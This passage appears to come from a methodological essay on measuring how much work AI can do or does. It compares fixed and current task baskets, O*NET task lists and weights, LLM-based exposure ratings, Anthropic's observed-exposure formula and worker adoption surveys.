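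The second row has the strangest result, since AGI would arrive and then cease to exist without the machines getting any worse. The word "outperform" suggests a test of ability, which favors the first two rows over the last two but gives no reason to choose one of the first two over the other.

"Economically valuable" is also ambiguous, because a task's value depends on which year's prices are used. Once machines do A for a tenth of the old cost, competition is likely to lower its price, and at the new price A is a small part of the economy. Automating A would therefore add little to AI's measured share of work at current prices, but a lot at 2018 prices.

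*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares rival definitions of AGI and finds that they lead to different conclusions about the same systems. Its test case is the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on performance could support the claim, but economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was substituting for labor. That evidence would be decisive only if OpenAI meant how work is actually divided between people and AI. Under a test of ability, a task would count as soon as AI could do it better than people, even if employers left it with people for years afterward.

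Aguilera Briones also points out that whoever fixes the definition decides when people can say that AGI has arrived. An undated definition leaves part of that decision until later, when a company, investor or regulator can choose the reading that suits them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged the difficulty. Newsio (2025) reports that he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because companies and individuals define it differently. One definition he mentioned was AI that can do "a significant amount of the work in the world", which is also a problem because the nature of work keeps changing. Setting a base year would solve that problem, though people would still have to agree on the year and the weights. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". This definition doesn't require a basket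 of work unless someone wants to turn it into a share of work.

### Does a fixed basket measure work that nobody does?

The main argument for freezing the basket is that the share then changes only when the scores do. If the share rises by ten points, either AI has improved or the raters have changed how they score, and the analyst can check which by rescoring the old systems under the new rule. If a forecaster predicts in 2023 that AI will reach some percentage of the 2020 basket, others can also judge that forecast later, and reorganising jobs can't change whether it was right.

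The fixed-basket share can end up describing work that people no longer do, and critics can object to it for that reason. By the end of the example, people spend no time on A or B, but machines do both and customers still want the results. Similarly, few people in rich countries harvest grain by hand, but everyone still depends on the harvest, and machines' ability to do it is a large part of what mechanisation achieved. A fixed-basket share of 100% means that machines can do everything that once filled the working week, which is an achievement even if people have found other things to do.

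The objection is stronger for tasks that neither people nor machines do any more. Computers ended the file clerk's keypunching by making punched cards unnecessary, so no machine had to take it over. Suppose 10 of A's 60 hours went on punching cards, and the software that does the rest of A needs no cards. An evaluator who tests the software on every task in the basket will find that it can't punch cards, so she will keep the fixed-basket share at 90% forever. If she instead counts a task as automated once a machine has removed the need for it, the share reaches 100%.

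Her second rule suits a measure of progress better, since people get those 10 hours back either way. But it is harder to apply before anyone has adopted the software, because she has to judge how employers would reorganise the work around it. The choice of rule would have made little difference in nineteenth-century manufacturing, where the operations that vanished had taken up only 3% of hand labor time. It could matter more in office work, because people spend much of that work passing information to one another, and an employer who automates both ends of an exchange may not need the exchange.

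A more serious limitation is that the fixed-basket share reaches its ceiling of 100% once machines can do A and B, and stays there even if they later become able to do C and D. People who now do C and D therefore can't use it to judge their own prospects. The current-basket share is the right measure for them, and it is 0% because machines can't yet do either task.

The result also depends heavily on the base period. At the end of the example, the fixed-basket share is 100% if the analyst's base is the starting week, 50% if it is the week with 50 hours of B and 50 of C, and 0% if it is the last week. The choice of base matters over centuries too. Davidson considers the objection that machines have already automated more than 70% of the tasks of 1700 without an explosion in growth, and he doesn't dispute the figure. An analyst using a basket from 1700 could therefore report a very high share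 before counting any AI.

Davidson answers that the speed of automation matters as well as the total. If machines take over 90% of tasks, all the workers move to the remaining 10%, and machines expand the output of the automated tasks to match, total output can rise tenfold. That is growth of less than 1% a year if it takes 300 years, but about 26% a year if it takes ten. He also expects AI to go on to full automation, which many growth models treat as different in kind from 90% automation. So anyone reporting a fixed-basket share should give both the base year and the years in which the share rose.

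The last year before the technology spread is a sensible base for measuring AI progress. An earlier base counts work that older machines took over as AI progress, and a later one leaves out work that AI has already taken over. Davidson's choice of 2020 therefore suits generative AI, although he says he picked the year for convenience. As the base year becomes more distant, an analyst can join a series of shorter comparisons into a linked share, but the resulting figure no longer refers to the work of any single year.

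Many published figures fall between the fixed-basket and current-basket shares by accident. An analyst who scores the latest release of O\*NET wants a current-basket share, but some of the task descriptions in it are several years old. If her list in the example were one move out of date, she would still be scoring 50 hours of B and 50 of C after people had moved on to C and D. She would report 50%, when the fixed-basket share was 100% and the current-basket share was zero. Readers can judge how much old descriptions affect her figure only if she publishes the date of each occupation's task description as well as the date of the release.

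## Building the task list and its weights

After deciding which work the share covers, an analyst needs a list of its tasks and a weight for each one. Most American studies take the list from O\*NET. Differences between two O\*NET releases can reflect the survey schedule rather than changes in the work. The choice of weights is less settled, because O\*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes.

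### How O\*NET gathers its tasks

Occupational analysts wrote O\*NET's first descriptions before the surveys began, according to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*. For each survey, the U.S. Department of Labor randomly samples workplaces and sends a standard questionnaire to workers there in the chosen occupations. Workers mark whether each listed task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it and how important it is. For about a quarter of occupations, experts identified by professional or trade associations answer instead, as *Summary Brief ONET* (2020) explains.

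The department says it collects data on about 200 occupations a year, but the number updated in each release varies. In 2021, O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* counted 100 updated occupations in the latest release. Release 30.0 brought new task ratings for 78 occupations, compared with 205 in release 31.0, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. O\*NET has survey data on 912 occupations, so updating them all would take nearly twelve years at 78 a year, rather than four or five at about 200. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) found that the oldest data in version 29.1 dated from 2006.

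This schedule can make gradual changes look sudden. Suppose a task falls steadily from 16% of an occupation's work to 8% over eight years, and O\*NET surveys the occupation only at the start and the end. The releases will show 16% for eight years and then 8%. An analyst comparing the last two releases would attribute eight years of change to one year's technology, and would find no change between any earlier pair.

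O\*NET also revises the list for reasons unrelated to any survey of the work. When it adopted a new classification of occupations in release 25.1, it added or updated task statements for 127 occupations. For 53 occupations, it used data from one or more older occupations until it could survey the new ones. Later, after a search by AI and subject experts, it added drone tasks to 55 occupations, though people in those jobs may already have been flying drones for years.

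Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, compared the task lists in O\*NET's 2018 and 2022 releases for occupations that they could match one to one. About 54% of these occupations had exactly the same tasks in both releases. Hand packers, team assemblers, dietitians and advertising managers were among those whose tasks changed most. The researchers conclude that the content of jobs changes substantially while their titles stay the same, and suggest that automation is a likely reason for the changes to packers' and assemblers' tasks.

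The survey schedule could explain much of the same result. If O\*NET updated about 100 occupations a year throughout the period, as it did in 2021, it reached roughly 400 of its 900 or so occupations in four years, or 44%. That is close to the 46% whose tasks changed, though the match may be a coincidence. The other 54% is not a reliable measure of how many occupations stayed the same, because a list can be unchanged either because workers confirmed the old tasks or because nobody asked them. To tell these apart, an analyst should compare only occupations that O\*NET surveyed twice, and divide the change by the years between the surveys rather than between the releases.

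### Job advertisements and worker surveys

Employers post job advertisements all the time, so these can reveal a change years before the next O\*NET survey. Meisenbacher and colleagues analysed 155 million advertisements, posted between 2015 and 2025, from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a non-profit network that distributes vacancies for more than 300,000 American employers. Their software picks out the sentences that describe a task, compares each one with more than 20,000 O\*NET task statements, and keeps the closest match if it is similar enough. They estimate that 85% of the matches it keeps are correct, but that it finds only 56% of the matches it should.

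Meisenbacher and colleagues' most striking example is software developers. In 2015 the task "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" was not among the ten most common in advertisements for developers. By 2025 it made up 43.8% of the top tasks. They suggest that employers may be organising work around project teams or using more outside contractors, but say the trend needs closer study.

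This increase may be smaller than it appears. When Meisenbacher and colleagues demonstrated the software on an advertisement for a barista, one of the five tasks it returned was the same one about project personnel. The advertisement mentions kindness, clean espresso machines and good coffee, but no projects. If vague sentences about responsibility tend to match that task, part of the increase among developers could come from a change in how employers write advertisements. The 43.8% is also a share of mentions, so developers may spend a much smaller share of their time assigning duties.

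As in the old newspaper advertisements, employers also leave out work that every applicant expects to do. In O\*NET, firefighters rate rescuing survivors as their most important task, and they also rate climbing ladders and handling hoses highly. But in almost 27,000 advertisements for firefighters, the most common match was "Participate in firefighting efforts", and ladders and hoses did not make the top fifteen. The software can also wrongly add tasks such as interviewing, because advertisements describe the interview that applicants will attend. Since it matches every sentence to an existing O\*NET statement, it can show that a known task is becoming more common but can't identify a task that O\*NET has never listed.

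An analyst can look for tasks missing from the list in employers' job advertisements. Chen and colleagues found that Chinese firms were asking for some skills before those skills appeared in lists based on O\*NET's 2022 release. But employers' wording is hard to compare. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple keyword search would find three skills in "proficiency in Python and R for data analysis" and only one in a request for "relevant software", though the two jobs may need the same skills. Employers can also change their wording when the work itself hasn't changed. American advertisements became noticeably easier to read after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Meisenbacher and colleagues suspect that recruiters had begun writing them with AI.

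A new survey of workers avoids most of these problems. Researchers can cover duties that employers take for granted, and ask workers to describe tasks missing from the list and say how many hours each task takes. But surveys are expensive. O\*NET's descriptions rest on an average of 71 responses per occupation, so refreshing all 912 occupations every year at that rate would take about 65,000 completed questionnaires. It makes more sense to use advertisements to find the occupations that seem to be changing, and then survey the people in them.

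### Tasks that bundle several activities

Many O\*NET statements describe more than one activity. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, give the example "diagnose and repair heating systems". AI may be able to diagnose a boiler from a description of the fault, but it can't replace a valve. A rater who has to give the whole task one score must guess at an average or let one half decide the result.

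Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split such tasks using O\*NET's own links between task statements and detailed work activities. They split one of a chiropractor's tasks, for instance, into gathering information from medical histories, examining patients and diagnosing conditions. Splitting every task this way turns 18,796 tasks into 23,850 task-activity pairs, or 27% more items to score. They keep the occupation attached to each pair because an activity can be ambiguous without it. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" means handling cash in a casino but confirming orders by email in an online shop.

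Splitting tasks can distort the weights. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, and one of them is split into three activities. If the analyst gives all twelve items equal weight, the split task rises from 10% of the job to 25%, although the job hasn't changed. She should instead divide the original 10% among the three activities. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) divides it evenly, since O\*NET has no data on how long each activity takes. An even split can be inaccurate. If a heating technician spends 30% of her time on diagnosis and repair together, it gives diagnosis a weight of 15%, but if diagnosis takes only a third of that time, the correct weight is 10%.

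Splitting a task can also leave parts that mix mental and physical work. The language models that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga used as raters scored the chiropractor's diagnosis as needing physical contact with the patient, just like the examination. An analyst who wants to separate the reasoning from the examination would have to write more detailed task descriptions herself.

Changes in the links between tasks and activities can also make the list appear to grow. Some tasks in earlier releases had no linked activity, and O\*NET filled in the missing links gradually. Counts of task-activity pairs from two releases are therefore comparable only if the analyst applies the same set of links to both.

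### Choosing the weights

The simplest choice is to give every task in an occupation the same weight, but the result then depends on how finely the list divides the job. A common refinement counts core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. O\*NET labels a task as core, roughly, if most people in the occupation do it and consider it important. But Chen and colleagues found that tasks often moved between the two labels from 2018 to 2022, and each move doubles or halves a task's weight relative to tasks whose label stays the same. O\*NET's importance ratings are another option, but they don't measure time spent. Firefighters rate rescues as more important than cleaning the station, but they probably spend more hours cleaning.

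Bouquet and Sheffi instead use how often people do each task to estimate its share of the job. They begin with the share of workers who do the task at all. If 80% do it, half of them daily and half about twice a week, then across the whole occupation 40% of workers do it daily, 40% do it about twice a week and 20% never do it.

Next they convert O\*NET's frequency categories into times per year. The scale runs from 0 for "never" through 1, 4, 24, 104, 260 and 780 to 2,080 for "hourly or more". Twice a week counts as 104 and daily as 260, the number of working days in a year. The average worker in the example therefore does the task

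0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 104 + 0.4 × 260 = 145.6 times a year.

Finally, they divide this number by the total for all the tasks in the occupation:

weight of task k = μₖ / Σ μⱼ

where μₖ is the number of times a year that the average worker does task k. These weights equal shares of working time only if every task takes equally long each time somebody does it. If task k takes dₖ hours, the correct share is μₖdₖ / Σ μⱼdⱼ, but O\*NET has no figures for d.

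Bouquet and Sheffi tested both the conversion and the assumption about duration. When they compressed the scale so that the top category counted 100 times as much as the lowest instead of 2,080 times, the new weights explained 97% of the variation in the old ones. With a scale based on a 365-day year, the figure fell to 67%. When they assumed that every nonroutine task takes twice as long as a routine one, the original weights explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they assumed five times as long, the figure was 56%. They consider the method robust, partly because they doubt that durations differ by more than ten to one. That seems too optimistic for office work, where a phone call may take two minutes and a report two days. People also tend to do long tasks less often, so the method probably gives too little weight to long tasks such as writing reports and too much to short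 ones such as answering calls.

To combine occupations, an analyst multiplies each task's share by the occupation's total hours or total pay. Bouquet and Sheffi applied both weightings to the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Tasks that language models could speed up enough to count as exposed, with or without additional software, made up 57% of working time and 66% of pay. The share of pay is higher because better-paid occupations do more of the tasks that require the additional software. Those tasks made up 42% of working time but just over half of all pay. Both exposed shares leave out occupations without usable frequency data, which account for about a third of employees' working hours.

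Weighting by time gives the share of people's working hours that AI could affect, and weighting by pay gives the share of labor costs. Neither figure is more correct, but pay weights involve a further assumption, because Bouquet and Sheffi, like Davidson, value every hour of a person's work at the same wage. An hour a surgeon spends dictating notes counts as much as an hour she spends operating, although a hospital could hire somebody else to take notes for far less.

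### One occupation under three sets of weights

Farm labor contractors recruit crews of farm workers and supervise them. Bouquet and Sheffi publish frequencies for the occupation's seven tasks. The hours in the table below are invented, but they add up to about 1,800 a year, which is plausible for a full-time job.

| Task | Times a year | Invented hours each time | Equal weight | Frequency weight | Time weight |
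|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise workers | 471 | 2 | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Employ foremen to deal with workers | 354 | 0.5 | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Pay wages | 343 | 0.25 | 14% | 17% | 5% |
| Provide food, water and sanitation | 287 | 0.5 | 14% | 15% | 8% |
| Recruit and hire | 246 | 1 | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Furnish tools | 142 | 0.25 | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| Direct and transport workers | 116 | 1.5 | 14% | 6% | 10% |

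If paying wages is the only task AI can do, the automatable share is 14% with equal weights, 17% with frequency weights and 5% with time weights. If supervising is the only task it can do, the same three shares are 14%, 24% and 52%. Frequency weights therefore don't always bring the share closer to the time-weighted one than equal weights do. For paying wages they move it further away, because contractors do this task often but spend little time on it.

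The frequency weights are also imprecise. The standard error for paying wages is 7.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 32%. If the weight were 10% in the next survey, the difference could easily come from sampling a different group of contractors. These errors partly cancel across hundreds of occupations, but an analyst reporting on a single occupation should publish the interval with the share.

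### Which weights to freeze and which to refresh

As in the nineteenth-century factories, automation changes time weights even when people keep doing the task. Suppose software cuts the time a contractor needs to pay wages from 15 minutes to three. Her time on the task falls from 86 hours a year to 17, and its time weight falls from 5% to 1%. If that is still the only task AI can do, the automatable share also falls to 1%, because the contractor has started using AI. The frequency weight stays at 17%, since she pays her workers as often as before. Frequency weights are therefore less sensitive to this kind of change, but they also don't measure the time the software saves. They fall only when contractors do the task less often or hand it over completely.

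Wage weights have a further problem, because automation also affects pay. Two occupations with equal hours and equal pay each have a weight of 50%. If automation lowers the relative wage in one by 12%, as Acemoglu and colleagues estimated for workers who lost 10% of their tasks, that occupation's weight falls to 0.88 / 1.88, or 47%, even if hours stay the same. The more exposed occupation then counts for less in the total. Its weight can also rise, because when software takes over the easy part of a job, the people qualified to do the rest may earn more.

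These effects distort a measure of AI progress but belong in a measure of current exposure, so what to freeze depends on the measure's purpose.

| Purpose | Task list and time shares | Hours worked in each occupation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure AI progress since a base year | Freeze | Freeze | Freeze |
| Find how much of today's working time is exposed | Refresh | Refresh | Not needed |
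| Find how much of today's pay is exposed | Refresh | Refresh | Refresh |
| Value the work people do now without the effect of changes in relative pay | Refresh | Refresh | Freeze |

An analyst freezing a basket at 2020 may need descriptions from a later release. The 2020 release may describe an occupation from a 2012 survey, while a later release has answers collected in 2021. The 2021 answers are closer to the base year, so the analyst should use them unless the new technology had already reached the occupation by then. She should also save the full wording of every task so that raters in 2030 can score the same statements.

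A researcher should update the parts of a task basket on different schedules. Statistics on employment and pay come out every year, so she can easily update the occupation weights annually, but updating the time shares within each occupation requires a new survey. If she updates only the employment figures, she should say so.

To measure machines' share of all work, an analyst needs employers' records of what their software and equipment produce and cost to run, as well as surveys of workers.

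## Scoring tasks from ratings and usage records

An analyst who has a list of tasks and a weight for each still needs to score them. Testing AI on nearly 19,000 tasks would be very expensive, so researchers usually use one of two other methods. They ask people or language models to judge what AI could do, which measures exposure, or they look for each task in records of how people use AI, which measures observed use. Either kind of score can change from one year to the next even if AI itself stays the same.

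### The halved-time test

Most current ratings are based on whether AI can halve the time a task takes, a test Eloundou, Manning and colleagues introduced in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Their raters put each task in one of four classes.

| Class | What it meant in 2023 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse | 0 |
| E1 | A chatbot such as ChatGPT can halve the time on its own | 1 |
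| E2 | The chatbot alone can't halve the time, but software built on top of it could | ½ |
| E3 | The time could be halved only with a system that also handles images | ½ |

Eloundou and colleagues gave E2 and E3 half credit because workers would save the time only after someone invested in further tools. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters find it easy to interpret.

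A score of 1 means that AI can save at least half the time, so a worker may still spend up to half the original time on the task. If every task in a basket scored 1, the automatable share would be 100%, but people might still work half their old hours. A score of ½ means that AI could halve the time if somebody built the software needed, not that AI can do half the task.

The human raters put 15% of tasks in E1. The exposed share is 31% with half credit for E2 and E3, and 47% with full credit. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Eloundou and colleagues used as a second rater, gave 14%, 35% and 56%. These totals are fairly close, but the people and the model often chose different tasks. They agreed on whether a task belonged in E1 for 81% of tasks, which is not much more than chance. Two raters who picked 15% and 14% of the tasks at random would agree on about 75%, because both would leave most tasks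 out. The human raters had experience reviewing language models' output, but they mostly didn't know which occupations the activities belonged to.

Mouchel and colleagues point to employment studies from 2026 that still rely on the 2023 scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that the scores describe what a language model could feasibly do in early 2023, and that others often leave out this limitation when they reuse them. An analyst who weights the scores by the latest employment figures is still using scores that are more than three years old.

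### Credit for software that nobody has built

In November 2026, Mouchel and colleagues published new ratings for all 18,796 occupation-task pairs. They used seven open-weight models as raters, so other researchers can download the models and repeat the exercise. They kept the four classes but updated the AI system that the raters had to consider, which is now an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software with the worker's own access. E2 covers tasks that need more than this, such as a direct connection to a company's internal databases.

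They varied two parts of the method. In half of the versions, each model also received up to five relevant passages from news and research, survey data on working conditions in the occupation, and instructions to split the task into parts and rate it by the part that takes the most time. They combined the seven models' scores either as a simple average or with weights chosen to match records of Claude use. The table shows how many American workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5 in each version.

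| | Simple average | Weighted to match Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| With context | 39.0 | 30.1 |

All four versions use the same models, rubric and tasks, so the difference between 69 million and 30 million does not reflect any difference in what AI can do. Matching the scores to Claude use lowers them, largely because few tasks show any recorded use, so the best fit comes from relying on whichever model gives the lowest scores. Qwen3 received half the total weight.

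The 2023 ratings put 36.2 million workers above 0.5, which is between the counts from the two versions with context. That comparison also depends on how much credit E2 and E3 receive, so the next table shows the number of workers above 0.5, in millions, for different amounts of credit.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 ratings | 2026, with context, simple average | 2026, with context, weighted to match Claude use |
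|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| ¼ | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| ½ | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| ¾ | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both 2026 versions count more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do with no credit, but far fewer with full credit. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in E2 or E3, the categories for tasks that future software could do, whereas the seven 2026 models with context put only 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven put more tasks than GPT-4 did in E1, the category for tasks that AI can do now.

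Mouchel and colleagues treat the amount of credit as a judgment that depends on what the index is for. For a measure of AI progress, giving no credit seems easiest to defend. If a task already scores ½ before anyone builds the software, building it can raise the score by only ½, so the measure counts half the progress before it happens. A government planning retraining over ten years has more reason to give full credit.

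Counting workers above a cutoff also exaggerates the effect of this choice. When the credit in the 2023 ratings rises from ¼ to ½, the number of workers above 0.5 more than triples, but average exposure rises only from 0.25 to 0.35. Many occupations score just below the cutoff, and a small increase in their scores moves all their workers above it. Reporting the average avoids this problem.

### Separating AI progress from a change of rater

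The differences between the 2023 and 2026 ratings don't measure AI progress, because Mouchel and colleagues changed the rubric, the raters and the instructions together. Of the 18,203 pairs labeled in both years, 6,328 changed class in the version with context and weights matched to Claude use. By their counts, 4,783 of these (76%) moved to a less exposed class. AI systems did not become less capable between 2023 and 2026, so the downward moves must come from the new method. For example, announcing flight delays, where a chatbot can write the announcement but a flight attendant still has to make it, went from E1 to E0.

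Some of the upward moves probably reflect progress. For example, the market research analysts' task of gathering data on competitors and analyzing their prices rose from E2 to E1, and an agent that browses the web can do much of it without further software. But the comparison can't show how many of the 1,545 upward moves reflect progress.

Changing only the rater can have a very large effect on exposure scores. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) had three leading models rate the same tasks with the 2023 rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the researchers, compares four models and reports that between 14% and 51% of occupations had "high direct exposure", depending on the model. Newer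 models might give higher scores partly because they interpret "language model" as a more capable system, but this is hard to tell from the scores alone.

A model's labels can also change with its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that changing only the temperature changed more than 20% of the labels, but fewer than 1.6% when the models also received evidence about AI and the occupation. The evidence makes the labels more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, since a misleading news article can push a model toward the same wrong answer every time.

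To isolate progress, an analyst should have the new raters score the old AI system as well as the new one, on the same tasks and with the same weights. The change in the published share then splits into two parts:

- AI progress = S(new AI, new raters) − S(old AI, new raters)
- Change of method = S(old AI, new raters) − S(old AI, old raters)

Suppose the old raters judged that the 2023 system could do 30% of the work, and the new raters judge that the 2026 system can do 40%. The published share has risen by ten points. If the new raters judge that the 2023 system could do only 22%, then AI progress raised the share by 18 points and stricter rating lowered it by eight. An analyst who compared only the published figures would miss almost half of the progress.

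A 2026 model was trained on about three more years of reports of AI successes, so it may overrate the 2023 chatbot, which would make the estimate of progress too low. The analyst can check for this by having the old raters score a description of the 2026 system. If the two estimates of progress differ widely, she should publish both. This check works only if the old raters are still available, which is a reason to use open-weight models and save the exact instructions.

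Mouchel and colleagues plan regular, dated releases that others can compare task by task. They will rate a task again only if the five most relevant passages about it change. This saves money, but a score can then rise because journalists have started writing about a task rather than because AI has become better at it. Rating some of the tasks again with the old passages would show how large this effect is.

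Yin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, reported in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, that the method is circular because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. They recommend reporting results from several models. This shows how much the models disagree, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Ratings by people who do the work would be a better check, but the November index has no outside human validation of its labels.

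### Anthropic's observed exposure

Usage records show what people do with AI, so they don't depend as heavily on a rater's imagination. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure. It combines Claude's usage records with the 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula for a task's score, which in simplified notation is

rᵢ = Uᵢ × Fᵢ × Aᵢ

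Uᵢ is a usage threshold. It equals 1 if task i appears at least 100 times in work-related records, and 0 otherwise. Since 100 records are about 0.0025% of the traffic, the whole sample must contain roughly 4 million. Fᵢ is a feasibility filter, equal to 1 if the 2023 ratings gave the task at least ½ and 0 if they gave it less. Aᵢ is an automation factor between ½ and 1, which is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it together:

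Aᵢ = ½ + ½ × (CᵢHᵢ + Pᵢ) / (Cᵢ + Pᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the number of work conversations about the task in Claude's chat application, and Hᵢ is the share of them in which the user hands the task over to Claude. Pᵢ is the number of requests that arrive from other software. Anthropic treats all these requests as automated because companies that connect Claude to their software have usually built it into a process.

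Suppose a task appears in 300 conversations and 100 requests from software, and users hand it over to the AI in 40% of the conversations. The fraction is (120 + 100) / 400, or 0.55, so the automation factor is 0.775. If the 2023 raters considered the task feasible, its score is also 0.775. Anthropic then averages the task scores within each occupation, weighting each task by its estimated time.

On this measure, Claude covers 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although the 2023 ratings suggest that language models could speed up 94%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with no coverage.

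Coverage of 33% does not mean that Claude does 33% of the work, because the formula doesn't count how often people do each task without Claude. The task in the example scores 0.775 whether a thousand people or a million do it for a living. Because of the threshold, a feasible task with 99 records scores 0, and one more record raises its score to at least ½.

A task's score can fall to zero even as people use AI for it more. Suppose a task appears 120 times in a sample of 4 million. Over the next year, use of Claude for that task grows fivefold, but total use grows tenfold. The task will then appear about 60 times in a new sample of 4 million, which is below the threshold, so its score will fall to zero. An analyst can avoid this by lowering the threshold in proportion to the growth in total use, so that it represents the same amount of use each year.

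The feasibility filter has a more lasting effect because it ties part of the measure to ratings from early 2023. The raters put 8,036 of the 18,203 matched pairs, or 44%, in E0. These pairs cannot score above zero, however often people use Claude for them, until Anthropic replaces the ratings. So far the filter excludes little use, since E0 tasks make up 3% of what is observed. But if AI becomes capable of tasks that were out of reach in 2023, the filter will exclude the use that shows this progress. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the 2023 ratings could be updated.

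The filter also biases tests against usage in favor of the 2023 ratings, because no E0 task can have a positive score. Mouchel and colleagues therefore repeated their test using only the tasks that pass the filter. Given one task with recorded use and one without, the 2023 ratings rank the used task higher about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), little better than the 50% expected by chance. The 2026 versions do so 64% to 67% of the time.

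### Counting tasks that have ever appeared

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, also includes a simpler figure, the share of jobs in which at least a quarter of the tasks have appeared in the records. The figure was 36% in the first report, in 2025, and later reached 49% when Anthropic counted every task seen until then.

A cumulative count like this can't fall. If people try Claude on a task, find the results poor and give up, the task stays in the count. It also stays if employers stop needing the task.

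The count can rise just because Anthropic has collected more records. A task that makes up 0.001% of traffic would appear about 40 times in 4 million records and 120 times in 12 million. If a task has to appear 100 times to count, pooling three samples of 4 million would add this one even if nobody had changed how they use Claude. This could explain some of the rise from 36% to 49%, as could new users or better models. Comparing random samples of equal size from each period would remove the effect of pooling.

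New tasks are a more serious problem for a measure of changing jobs. A job with 20 listed tasks, five of which have appeared in the records, just meets the requirement of a quarter. If the people in that job take up ten new tasks and use no AI for any of them, the true figure is five out of 30, or 17%, and the job should drop out of the count. It stays in because the new tasks aren't on the list. If they do use Claude for a new task, such as checking the work of other AI agents, the software that classifies the records has to assign it to an old task or leave it out.

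### Asking workers which tasks they use AI for

Unlike a chatbot provider's records, a survey can include people who don't use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, with about 5,000 responses in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker named an occupation and then saw its ten most important activities according to O\*NET. Workers marked the activities they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. An activity's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who regularly use generative AI for it.

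Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The table shows how adoption rates vary across occupations and tasks.

| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | over 80% | over 40% |
| Above 50% | about 40% | under 3% |
| Above 70% | about 15% | none |

Rates of AI use are higher for occupations than for tasks because a worker counts as a user in her occupation if she uses AI for any task. If she does five tasks and has an independent 30% chance of using AI for each, the chance that she uses it for at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In reality the chances aren't independent, since the same people tend to use AI for many tasks. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%.

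These differences between workers suggest that adoption could keep rising even if AI stopped improving. Among current users in the same occupation, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than those who hadn't. Keen users probably also started earlier, so experience may not explain the whole difference. But people who use AI for one task seem more likely to try it on others, and Bick and colleagues find signs of this even after allowing for differences in keenness. A rise in a usage-based share is therefore not enough to conclude that AI has become more capable.

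The survey also helps show how much credit E2 tasks deserve. When Bick and colleagues compared adoption rates with the 2023 ratings, E1 alone explained 7% of the variation between tasks. Giving E2 and E3 half credit raised this to 34%, and full credit raised it to 44%. Full credit probably fits best because by 2025 companies had built much of the software that the 2023 raters imagined, or because newer chatbots no longer needed it. The ratings still left much of the variation unexplained. For example, they predicted that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but only 8% did. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold back adoption in clerical work.

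The figures for individual tasks are less certain. Ten tasks show an adoption rate of exactly zero, including recording repairs, which AI could plausibly help with. Bick and colleagues include any task with at least 20 responses, and a sample of 20 would contain no users about one time in eight even if the true rate were 10%.

### Why chat records and the survey disagree

Chat records and surveys appear to measure different things, because they rank tasks differently. Bick and colleagues compared each task's share of AI use in their survey with its share in records from three chatbots. The correlation was 0.34 for Anthropic's Claude, 0.11 for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 0.10 for Microsoft's Copilot. The chatbots' records also correlate weakly with one another, at 0.08 to 0.38.

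One reason is that a task's share of chats is not an adoption rate. In Bick and colleagues' notation,

cₜ = ωₜ aₜ nₜ / C

where ωₜ is the task's share of all work, aₜ its adoption rate, nₜ the number of chats it takes, and C the total number of chats. Suppose one task makes up 10% of work and takes ten chats each time, while another makes up 40% and takes one chat. If the adoption rate is 20% for both, the smaller task will still generate two and a half times as many chats.

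A larger part of the disagreement seems to come from how companies assign chats to tasks. O\*NET often describes a task by its purpose, but the software that assigns chats to tasks classifies them mainly by activity. For example, an economics professor who asks for help with a dataset is doing what O\*NET calls "Research topics in area of expertise". The software usually has no information about her job, so it may assign the chat to "Analyze data to identify trends", which O\*NET doesn't list among her tasks.

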